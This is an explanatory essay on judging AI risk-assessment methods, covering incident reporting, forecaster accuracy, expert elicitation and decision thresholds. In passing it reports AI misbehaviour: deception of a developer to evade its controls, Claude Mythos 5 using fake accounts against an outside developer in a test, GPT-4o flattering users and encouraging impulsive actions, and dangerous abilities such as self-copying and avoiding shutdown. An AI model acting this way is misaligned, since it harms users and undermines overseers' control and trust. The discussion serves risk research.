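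Airline safety rankings were also unstable. The FAA study ranked eight airlines by death risk over three ten-year periods, each overlapping the next by five years. A different airline came first each time, and each of these airlines was in the bottom half in the other two periods. Likewise, a risk assessment method chosen because it had the best record over the last few AI incidents could do poorly on later ones.

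Broad groups were easier to tell apart. The death risk was about 1 in 2 million on small commuter planes and 1 in 7 million on domestic jets, and Barnett and Wang put the probability of a gap this large arising by chance at 1%. Similarly, researchers may be able to show that AI agents with access to other software cause more harm than plain chatbots long before they can rank AI companies by safety.

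Incident counts also mislead because airlines report different shares of their incidents. Suppose two airlines each make 100,000 flights. The first has 200 incidents and reports 90% of them, while the second has 400 and reports 30%. The published figures are 180 and 120, so the airline with half as many incidents looks 50% worse. The *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index* warns that publishing such figures could give diligent airlines a reason to report less. The regulator also watches airlines with warning signs more closely, which may prevent the accidents those signs would have predicted.

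Underreporting is less of a problem for reactors because the NRC keeps its own inspectors at every plant and can punish failures to report. Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute". AI developers have no such inspectors, so AI incident counts are closer in completeness to the airlines' figures than to the reactors'.

### What AI incident databases count

The main AI incident databases count different things, according to a comparison of their definitions by Sidhu and colleagues. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harm and near harm. The AIAAIC Repository also includes potential harm, but only from events that become public. The OECD defines an incident as an event that led to harm. If police arrested a criminal who had obtained working attack code from Model M but not yet used it, the case could appear in the first two databases but would not meet the OECD's definition.

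The legal definitions also exclude some near misses from which other developers could learn a lot. California's SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but not if this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. In the AISI test of July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to target an outside software developer rather than its own developer. Unless the episode caused serious harm that has not come to light, it seems to meet neither California's definition nor the EU's.

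The Stanford AI Index reported 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Like its earlier figures, this increase does not measure a rise in risk. It would be fully explained if the use of AI had grown by 30% and the share of incidents that were recorded had grown by 20%.

Counting rules can have as large an effect. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a failure that recurs, or that harms many people through one model, counts as one incident or many. Gaps in a definition can also leave events unreported. According to a study that Wei and Heim cite, some US states once exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies then did not report cases in which the thieves also took the key.

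According to Wei and Heim, only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted incident-reporting requirements specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025. These usually cover only severe harm, so learning about near misses depends mostly on voluntary reports. In aviation, NASA collects such reports for the FAA and removes the names, and with some exceptions the FAA can't use them to punish anyone. The scheme has received more than two million reports since 1975. A railway scheme modelled on it attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers, who compete fiercely and share little about their models, would join more readily.

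Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a definition of "incident" that would include near misses. Before release, a developer would write down its argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat to national security. Any later event that weakened a claim in the argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to the government within 24 hours. For instance, the developer might claim that Model M can't help someone without security training to find and exploit a flaw in a realistic setting. If the model helped even one amateur do so, that would be an incident, whether or not harm followed.

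This definition would be particularly useful for judging methods. Each claim rests on some test or expert judgment, and an incident would show which one had failed. But a developer that made only vague claims would have few incidents to report, so the definition needs a regulator who can reject vague arguments before release.

### What a near-miss report should record

A useful report includes enough detail to calculate a rate and estimate how close the event came to a disaster. The table gives an invented case in which a criminal used Model M to break into a hospital group.

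| What to record | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 40 million coding tasks that month | Turning counts into rates |
| How far the event got | The attacker got into the network, but the attack did not spread | Estimating the remaining distance to disaster |
| Barriers that failed | The model's refusals and the developer's misuse filter | Finding what to repair |
| Barrier that held | The hospital group's network monitoring | Finding what prevented the disaster |
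| How people found out | The hospital group's security company told the developer | Estimating how many cases go unreported |
| Shared cause | The same jailbreak as in six earlier reports | Not counting one flaw seven times |
| Earlier assessments | The red team's report, the test scores and both forecasts, all dated | Checking the methods |

The unit of exposure should be based on the activity that carries most of the risk. About 70% of the accidents that destroy airliners happen during takeoff, initial climb and landing, which take up about 6% of flying time, so most researchers divide the number of accidents by flights rather than hours, as the *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index* explains. For cyberattacks, the number of coding tasks is probably a better unit than the number of conversations, because most conversations have nothing to do with code.

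An incident report can easily leave out the barrier that held, because it focuses on what went wrong. Suppose the victims' defences stopped 38 of the 40 break-ins and the developer's monitoring stopped two. The absence of a large attack would then be evidence about the victims' defences, but hardly any evidence about the developer's safeguards. If the next wave of attacks hit companies with weaker defences, the same model could do far more damage.

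Whoever runs the scheme should also keep its criteria fixed, or apply both the old and new criteria for a year after any change. Otherwise, better reporting will at first look like a sudden rise in incidents.

### Reviewing one incident fairly

After a serious incident, a fair review of risk assessment methods collects the results each method gave before the release, along with its results for comparable releases that were not followed by an incident. If the review covered only the incident, a method that predicts harm from every release would look successful, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. The review should rely on documents dated before each release, because people who had a slight doubt at the time may later remember it as a warning.

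An incident at OpenAI in April 2025 is a good case to practise on. The company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the update made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April, began to withdraw the update on 28 April and published an account of its mistakes on 2 May.

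According to that account, the company's evaluations had generally looked good before the release, and a small trial suggested users liked the new version. But some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI chose not to hold back the update on these impressions alone. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The record does not clearly show that expert testers predict trouble better than evaluations do. The testers deserve credit for a vague warning, but they had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The evaluations didn't measure sycophancy because OpenAI had no test for it among those it used to decide on releases. Their good scores may have been accurate for the behaviours they covered, but it was a mistake to treat those scores as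 evidence about the update as a whole.

The user trial was the most serious failure, because people often like being flattered and a sycophantic model can therefore score better. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the signal that was keeping sycophancy in check. The trial therefore measured the same kind of approval that had probably helped cause the fault, so adding more users would not have corrected the problem.

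The strength of the testers' doubts as evidence depends on how often they also had doubts about updates that turned out well. OpenAI mentions five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, but does not give the testers' views on the others. Suppose that one update in twenty is bad, and that testers voice doubts about 80% of bad updates. If they also voice doubts about 10% of good updates, a doubt raises the probability that an update is bad from 5% to about 30%, which is a strong reason to wait. If they voice doubts about 80% of good updates, a doubt leaves the probability at 5%. The April incident can't show which case is closer to the truth, because testers would be equally likely to voice doubts about a bad update in both.

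Any updates that OpenAI held back or changed because testers had doubts belong in a separate group, since nobody can know whether releasing them unchanged would have caused trouble.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to testers' impressions, even when the measured results look good. The incident alone justifies the new tests, because it exposed a kind of failure that the old ones didn't cover. Whether testers' impressions deserve more weight depends on what the testers said about the other updates, which OpenAI could check if it kept their comments.

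## Judging experts and forecasters by other questions

OpenAI could judge its testers by what they had said about earlier updates. A developer can judge a specialist panel or a forecasting crowd similarly, by their answers to questions with known outcomes. Nobody in either group has a track record of forecasting $100 million AI attacks, but many will have made forecasts about elections, oil prices or benchmark scores. If the crowd did better on those, the developer might prefer its estimate of 0.3% to the panel's 4%.

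This assumes, first, that accuracy is a lasting trait, and the evidence for that is good. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, analysed two seasons of a geopolitical tournament sponsored by US intelligence. Traits such as intelligence helped to predict who would be accurate while there were few results, but past accuracy became the stronger predictor as results came in. Superforecasters became known through an earlier tournament with the same sponsor. Over four years and more than 400 questions, their research programme's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals, according to Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*. The rivals included a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. The programme's scores were partly due to its methods of combining forecasts, so they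 are weaker evidence of any one superforecaster's accuracy.

The second assumption is that skill carries over to much rarer events, but the evidence for this is poor. The tournament's organisers chose questions about events that experts had judged between 10% and 90% likely. Calling every small risk 2% would barely have lowered a forecaster's score on such questions, but it would make a 0.3% risk look the same as a 4% risk. Tetlock and colleagues, who ran the programme, wrote in 2022 that nobody had tested superforecasters on extreme risks, and that there were sound statistical reasons to expect their methods to help less as events get rarer.

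Even if forecasters' skill on other questions carried over fully to serious AI incidents, they would still raise many false alarms. Tetlock and colleagues give rough figures for forecasters who catch half of all events. When no event occurs, a superforecaster still raises a false alarm 16% of the time, and an ordinary forecaster 31% of the time. For an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance, the superforecaster would raise about 320 false alarms for each event caught, and the ordinary forecaster about 620.

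Distant deadlines are also a problem, because forecasters learn from feedback and a question about 2050 gives them none for decades. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) adds that short-range questions may teach the wrong habits. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice about next month but may mislead forecasters about the next 20 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes using track records to weight long-range forecasts as an open problem.

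Forecasting programs are an example of skill that did not transfer from one kind of question to another. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models from about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, they did significantly worse. The institute is now measuring skill at conditional questions with Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay with one thing changed. The same method might work for rare events, because researchers could replay a game 10,000 times and count how often a disaster occurs.

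### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The main test of the assumption with human forecasters is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions with short, medium and long deadlines, and debated them in teams. By mid-2025, the institute could score 38 of the questions.

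The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 12%, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. For 2030, the figures were 0.01% and 0.35%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, did not materially change either group's forecasts.

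Neither superforecasters nor experts were clearly more accurate on the 38 questions, so their scores do not give a reason to trust one group's view of the risk over the other's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, which was not statistically significant. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

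Accuracy depended much more on how the organisers combined the forecasts than on whom they asked. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one more accurate than five in six of the others. The median helps because individual errors partly cancel, but it doesn't remove an error that most of the group shares.

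Individual forecasters did not beat two formulas that need no judgment, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Median forecasts did no better than the trend formula and slightly better than the no-change formula, though the evidence for that advantage is weak. The formulas did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A specialist may therefore beat the public on such questions just by knowing that most things stay the same.

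The institute also checked whether the more accurate people held different views about long-term risk. The correlations between short-run accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

### What a near-zero correlation can rule out

If the 169 participants were independent, a measured correlation of zero would have a 95% interval of about −0.15 to 0.15, which would rule out a strong link between people's scores on these 38 questions and their estimates of the risk. The participants talked to each other for months, so the real interval is somewhat wider. For the 30 or so AI experts alone, the interval would be about −0.36 to 0.36 under the same assumption.

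A score on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero:

measured correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability here is the correlation between the same people's scores on two such sets of questions. If it were 0.4, the result would be compatible with a true correlation between skill and risk estimates as large as 0.24. If it were 0.1, the limit would be nearly 0.5. Low reliability is quite possible, because the questions cover only a few subjects and the outcomes of several are linked. Aldous found that simulated tournaments of 100 questions often fail to identify the best forecasters, and this tournament had 38.

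The result is compatible with a moderate link, in either direction, between general forecasting skill and beliefs about risk. It is also compatible with a stronger link between those beliefs and accuracy on AI questions alone, which were a minority of the 38. But it undermines the argument that the developer should believe the crowd's 0.3% because accurate people tend to give low numbers. Any such tendency in this tournament was too small to detect.

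More questions resolve in 2030, and some will show which group forecast better. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, whereas a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 (0.99/0.91).

### Forecasts of AI progress

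The groups were equally accurate overall, but their accuracy differed greatly on AI. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
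| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' probabilities were two to four times as high for each of the four results. If the results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so together they may be little more evidence than one result, which would favour the experts by about 3 to 1. The experts also did not do well in absolute terms, since their probabilities implied a 0.2% chance of all four happening, again assuming independence.

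The same thing has happened since. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. What they expected in six months took between six and 18 months.

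Todd's own forecasts show how large the misses were. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was more than most of the panel expected. The score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The specialists also greatly underestimated progress in mathematical research. In December 2024 the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize class until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the prize problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%.

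Todd's comparison is informal. It covers different kinds of forecasts without a common score, and most of the misses have the same cause, since progress sped up after 2024 and people expected it to slow again. Forecasters did better in other comparisons. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The one bad miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median was 62% and the result was 82%, so the survey gives less reason to trust forecasts of cyberattacks.

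Expecting faster progress is not a safe rule either. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, predicted very fast progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July 2026 their preliminary figure was about 75%. The scenario's errors were smaller than most, but they were overestimates.

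### Do superforecasters just give low numbers?

Superforecasters may expect less change than other people do, which would explain most of these results. Their forecasts would then be more accurate than other people's when little happens and less accurate when a lot does.

Such a lean can decide a tournament even when neither forecaster has any skill. Suppose one forecaster answers 5% to each of 40 questions and another answers 20%, so neither separates likely events from unlikely ones. Under the Brier score, each event that happens favors the second forecaster by seven times as much as each non-event favors the first. They tie if exactly five of the 40 events happen. The first wins if fewer happen, and the second wins if more do.

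The 2022 tournament allows a rough test, because some of its subjects changed much more than others. The experts' forecasts were closer on AI, where a lot happened, while the superforecasters' were closer on climate technology, where little did. The superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, the experts expected 0.60 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. The superforecasters also predicted a price of $4.50 a kilogram for hydrogen made with renewable electricity, compared with the experts' $3.50 and an actual price of $7.50. The forecasts of the laboratory trial with novices fit this pattern too, since few novices succeeded and the superforecasters had given the lowest numbers.

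The hydrogen question shows that the superforecasters lean towards predicting less change, which only sometimes means predicting low numbers. The lean is a matter of degree, since people who always predicted that nothing would happen would hardly have made a forecast 32 times too high for carbon capture. The lean alone is also unlikely to explain the superforecasters' earlier wins, because their rivals had four years to copy it.

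Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain only part of the disagreement about AI disasters. If superforecasters gave low risks only because they expected slow progress, their estimates should rise to match the experts' when they assume fast progress. In a survey after the tournament, respondents estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%, so the gap narrowed from about ninefold to sixfold. The respondents still disagreed mostly about what advanced AI would do, and no benchmark result is direct evidence about that.

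The lean could help or hurt forecasts on the cyberattack question, because a $100 million attack depends on both the model's abilities and how quickly criminals start using them. The lean has made forecasts of AI's abilities less accurate, but so far it hasn't hurt forecasts of AI's wider effects. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. The developer can at least measure its own crowd's lean by asking about both fast-moving and slow-moving subjects and scoring them separately. If the crowd's forecasts are too low on the fast-moving subjects and about right on the slow ones, its average score will mostly reflect the mix of questions.

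### Cooke's classical model

Tournaments take years, and a specialist panel usually has no track record. Roger Cooke's classical model instead uses seed questions, which come from the panel's own field and have answers that the organisers know but the specialists don't. For a cybersecurity panel, one might be the number of ransomware attacks on hospitals in an unpublished police survey. For each seed question, every specialist gives the three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, a 50% and a 95% chance of falling below.

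These values divide the possible answers into four bins. Over many seeds, 5% of the true answers should fall in a calibrated specialist's lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. To compare the actual shares s with these expected shares p, the organisers calculate 2N Σ s ln(s/p), where N is the number of seeds. They look the result up in a standard statistical table (chi-square with three degrees of freedom) to get the calibration score, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated specialist would do at least this badly by luck.

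A specialist can be well calibrated just by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so there is also an information score, Σ p ln(p/r), where r is the share of the plausible range that each bin covers. On a scale of 0 to 100, values of 20, 50 and 80 score 0.23, and values of 45, 50 and 55 score 1.76. Each specialist's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score. The table is an invented example with 20 seeds.

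| | Specialist A | Specialist B | Specialist C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers in each bin | 1, 10, 8, 1 | 2, 8, 7, 3 | 4, 6, 6, 4 |
| Calibration score | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.006 |
| Typical values | 20, 50, 80 | 35, 50, 65 | 45, 50, 55 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 0.79 | 1.76 |
| Product | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Weight | 50% | 48% | 2% |

Specialist C was far too confident and gets almost no weight, because the true answer fell outside C's range on eight of 20 questions when only two misses were expected. B is less well calibrated than A but more precise, so the two get nearly the same weight. If A, B and C put the chance of a large attack at 1%, 4% and 10%, the weighted average is 2.6%, compared with 5% if everyone counts equally.

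The usual evidence for the method is cross-validation, in which researchers calculate the weights from some of the seed questions and test them on the rest. Colson and Cooke did this for 33 studies in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017). Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the studies on the product of calibration and information. But the gain came from narrower ranges, and equal weights were better calibrated on the held-back questions, which matters if the main worry is false confidence about a disaster.

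With only twenty seeds, a few answers can also change the weights a lot. If one of A's answers from each of the two middle bins had fallen in the lowest bin instead, A's calibration score would have dropped from 0.97 to 0.38 and its weight from 50% to 28%. A more serious problem is that cross-validation only tests seeds against other seeds, so it can't show that the weights suit the question the panel was hired to answer, which is usually about something that has never happened.

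A specialist who is wrong about AI could easily do well on the seed questions. Someone who has studied ransomware for 20 years may know the typical ransom, the number of gangs and the share of victims who pay, and be properly unsure about the rest. That person would get most of the weight. If the specialist also assumes that criminals will keep working as they did before they had Model M, the panel's forecast will reflect that mistake, and no seed question drawn from past records would have revealed it. Seed questions about recent AI results would be a better check, though they go out of date quickly.

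### Logical consistency

Assessors can check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other without knowing any outcomes. An attack that costs more than $1 billion also costs more than $100 million, so the first can't be more likely than the second. The chance of an attack over two years can't be lower than the chance over the first year. Himmelstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that skilled forecasters tend to be highly consistent in this way.

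Inconsistent forecasts also always contain an avoidable error. A forecaster who gives a 4% chance of an attack and a 90% chance of no attack has left 6% unaccounted for. Changing the answers to 7% and 93% would improve the total Brier score whatever happened, lowering it from 1.732 to 1.730 if there is an attack and from 0.0116 to 0.0098 if there isn't. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that such an improvement always exists, so the organisers can identify the error on the day the forecast comes in.

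In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median estimates of the risk of human extinction by 2100 were 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear weapons, 0.012% from engineered and natural diseases together, and 0.0043% from natural disasters. These add up to about 0.47%. When asked separately for the total, the superforecasters gave a median of 1%. Other causes could account for the difference, and medians of separate questions need not add up exactly. But one person who gave all these answers would have to believe that unnamed causes are more likely than AI to end humanity. Either the total is too high or some of the parts are too low, and this check doesn't show which.

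Passing a consistency check is much weaker evidence about a forecaster than failing one. Someone convinced that AI stopped improving in 2024 could give a 0.01% chance of a $100 million attack, a 0.001% chance of a $1 billion attack, and correspondingly higher chances over longer periods. These forecasts would be consistent, but all of them could be a hundred times too low. A developer can use consistency checks to return forecasts for review, or to give less weight to people who repeatedly contradict themselves.

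### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two separate groups, and each person predicts the median forecast of the other group. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. Because scoring doesn't depend on the outcome, the organisers can award the prizes within days, even for a question about 2100.

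The reasoning is that the best way to guess what careful people will conclude is to work out the answer carefully oneself. But forecasters can also win by agreeing on an answer that none of them has worked out carefully. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) imagine three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each could answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work, and they win only if they all agree. Any of the three answers is stable, because once all three forecasters give it, nobody gains by changing alone. Only 500 million remains stable if everyone knows that one forecaster always does the serious work and expects anyone who does it to reach the same answer.

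In a randomized experiment on questions with known outcomes, forecasters paid this way were as accurate as those paid by a proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with neither incentive. A second study had superforecasters predict each other's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. Those forecasts could never be checked against outcomes, because only one version of the pandemic took place. Karger and colleagues think the resulting ranking of policies holds up well in hindsight, which is encouraging, but their assessment is also a judgment.

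The method discourages people from using what only they know. If a forecaster has read an important article that nobody in the other group will have seen, they do better by ignoring it. Larger groups reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Group size doesn't help with a secret, such as an unpublished red-team result, because each person's chance of finding it is close to zero. The developer should therefore give both groups everything it knows before they start.

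The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions, and the people who did best at it gave lower risks. The five AI experts in the top fifth put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the experts. The top fifth of superforecasters put it at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Hadshar suggests that this might justify giving the lower numbers more weight, but also offers a reason not to. Superforecasters scored better overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they knew and had talked to for years. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

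In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call such scores a "silver standard" and want researchers to trust them only where they prove useful, for instance by predicting accuracy on questions that do resolve. That link exists for short-range questions, but nobody has shown it for long-range ones.

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for matching any error the other group shares. If superforecasters expect too little change, a forecaster scores best by expecting too little change as well. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the problems in September. Even so, a forecaster who predicted exactly 5% would have had a perfect reciprocal score, and one who said 60% would have scored near the bottom.

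## Deciding when no method has been validated

Track records and reciprocal scores can't show whether the crowd's 0.3% or the panel's 4% is closer to the truth, and the developer still has to decide what to do about Model M. Before it spends more on the question, it should check whether the answer would change the decision.

### When the disagreement matters

Suppose a safeguard costs $500,000 per release and would stop any attack, and an attack would cost about $100 million. The safeguard is worth buying if the probability of an attack is above 0.5% ($500,000 divided by $100 million). Method A estimates the probability at 1% and method B at 3%. The developer should buy the safeguard whichever method is right, so finding out which one is right wouldn't change the decision.

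The threshold is higher if the safeguard would stop only some attacks:

cost of the safeguard / (cost of an attack × share of attacks stopped)

If the safeguard stops a quarter of attacks, this comes to 2%, and the two methods lead to different decisions. On average, buying the safeguard loses $250,000 if A is right and gains $250,000 if B is right. A developer that thinks A and B equally likely to be right expects to break even whether it buys or not. If it knew which was right, it would buy only when B was, for an average gain of $125,000. That is the most it should pay, per release, for evidence about which method is right. (A company that a $100 million loss would bankrupt should use a lower threshold than the formula gives.)

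Evidence about the safeguard may be more useful to gather than evidence about the risk. It would take at least 300 releases to tell whether method A or method B is more accurate, but engineers might be able to test the safeguard on recorded attacks in a week. If it stopped 60% of them, the threshold for buying it would fall to 0.83%, and the results of both methods would again support buying it.

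When there are several estimates, the developer should examine the one that falls on the opposite side of the threshold from the others. The developer has 0.3% from the crowd, 2.4% from the scenario model and 4% from the panel. At a threshold of 1%, only the crowd's estimate is too low to justify buying, so the developer should ask why the crowd thinks the risk is so low. At 3%, only the panel's estimate is high enough to justify buying, so the developer should look at the panel's reasons instead.

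It also matters whether a method is likely to overestimate or underestimate risk. Jackson and colleagues note that a lower bound on risk may be good enough for some decisions and not for others. If the scenario model leaves out some routes to harm, its 2.4% estimate is a lower bound, which still justifies a safeguard with a threshold of 2%. A lower bound of 1% would not justify omitting that safeguard. They also suggest that agreement on which safeguards help most may matter more than accurate risk figures. A developer could use such agreement to decide which safeguards to add first, but would still need another way to decide when to stop adding them.

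The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure in advance how much each piece of evidence would change people's minds. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), it brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. They looked for questions whose answers, mostly due by 2030, would most change their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. One of the strongest questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. AI's near-term economic effects, though often debated, looked much less informative.

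At the end, the median estimates were still 20% and 0.12%, and the institute expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap. Anyone whose threshold lies well inside that gap can't count on evidence from the next few years to bring the two groups' estimates together.

### Combining methods instead of choosing one

If the threshold falls between two estimates, the developer can combine them. *Bayesian model averaging of risk set probabilities using a geometric representation* (2026), a paper on extreme events, argues that averaging may be better than picking one model when there is too little data to check any of them.

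The technique reviewed in *Bayesian model averaging* (2015) starts by giving each method a weight, the probability that it is the right one. After each outcome, the assessor multiplies each method's weight by the probability that method gave to the outcome, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. With equal starting weights, the blended estimate from A (1%) and B (3%) is 2%. Twenty releases without an incident favour A by 1.5 to 1 (the likelihood ratio calculated earlier), so the weights become about 60% and 40%. The new estimate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 3%, or 1.8%.

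The 20 releases moved the estimate by only 0.2 percentage points. The choice of starting weights makes a much bigger difference:

| Starting weights (A, B) | No releases yet | 20 releases, no incident | 20 releases, one incident | 100 releases, no incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 20% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 50%, 50% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 20%, 80% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 1.7% |

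After 20 clean releases, a developer with a threshold of 2% should buy the safeguard if it started out trusting B, but not if it started out trusting A or neither. The decision still depends on its initial opinion because A and B gave almost the same probability to every clean release. All three rows fall below 2% after about 68 clean releases.

*Credal Model Averaging for classification* (2014) argues that equal weights are not neutral, because a starting probability of 50% expresses indifference between two options rather than ignorance. It instead keeps the whole range of starting probabilities that experts gave. The developer can do the same and check whether the decision changes anywhere in the range.

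It is often easier to find the weight at which the decision would change. With a threshold of 1%, the developer should buy the safeguard unless it gives the crowd more than 81% of the weight. Neither group's record justifies that much confidence in the crowd. With a threshold of 2%, the decision changes at 54%, and reasonable people could disagree about whether the crowd deserves that much weight.

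Estimating the weights from a handful of outcomes alone would be worse. The review *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) found that Bayesian methods and simple ones such as equal weighting work better with sparse data than conventional statistical models do.

Bayesian averaging also assumes that one of the methods is right. If the true rate is 2%, the weights will eventually settle on B, and the blended estimate will move from the correct 2% to 3%. Adding a few more candidates at the start, such as the baseline and a value halfway between A and B, makes this less likely.

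Methods that share data or experts should not count as independent. Weighting the crowd, the scenario model and the panel equally gives an estimate of 2.2%, above the 2% threshold for buying the safeguard. But if the panel's specialists also supplied most of the scenario model's numbers, the panel and the scenario model are closer to one source than two. If they share half the weight and the crowd gets the other half, the estimate falls to 1.75%, and the safeguard is no longer worth buying.

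The same problem occurs inside a risk model. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be linked. Language models used in place of specialists also have hidden overlap, because they learned from much of the same text. A developer can find most of the overlaps by listing the people, data, benchmarks and language models behind each method and looking for names that appear twice.

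### Whether to use such probabilities in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. A government that restricts the open release of AI models, for instance, disadvantages people who would benefit from them, so it must be able to justify its estimate to those people. Narayanan and Kapoor see three possible justifications and think each one fails.

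Past experience is one basis for estimating risk. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from a reference class, a set of similar past cases such as drivers in the same city. Choosing the class always takes some judgment, but for car accidents a different choice might change the estimate by only 20%. The choice is harder for wars and treaties, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is no suitable class for extinction from AI. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. None of these is evidence about the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

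A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them, because the system is purely physical. AI risk depends on technological progress and how governments respond, which no theory covers.

That leaves personal judgment, and people's judgments differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at least 100 times lower. Narayanan and Kapoor add that track records can't show whom to believe, because scores barely penalise people who overestimate rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know every true probability, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that showing the other is better would take about 100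 million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score.

These figures overstate the difficulty, because they are for two forecasters who answer different questions, with probabilities anywhere from 0 to 100%. If both answered the same questions, with true probabilities spread evenly below 1%, roughly 1,000 questions would give a 95% chance that the logarithmic score ranks the forecasters correctly. But the argument about reference classes still applies, because those questions would be about other subjects, and nobody could be sure that skill at answering them carries over to forecasting AI catastrophe.

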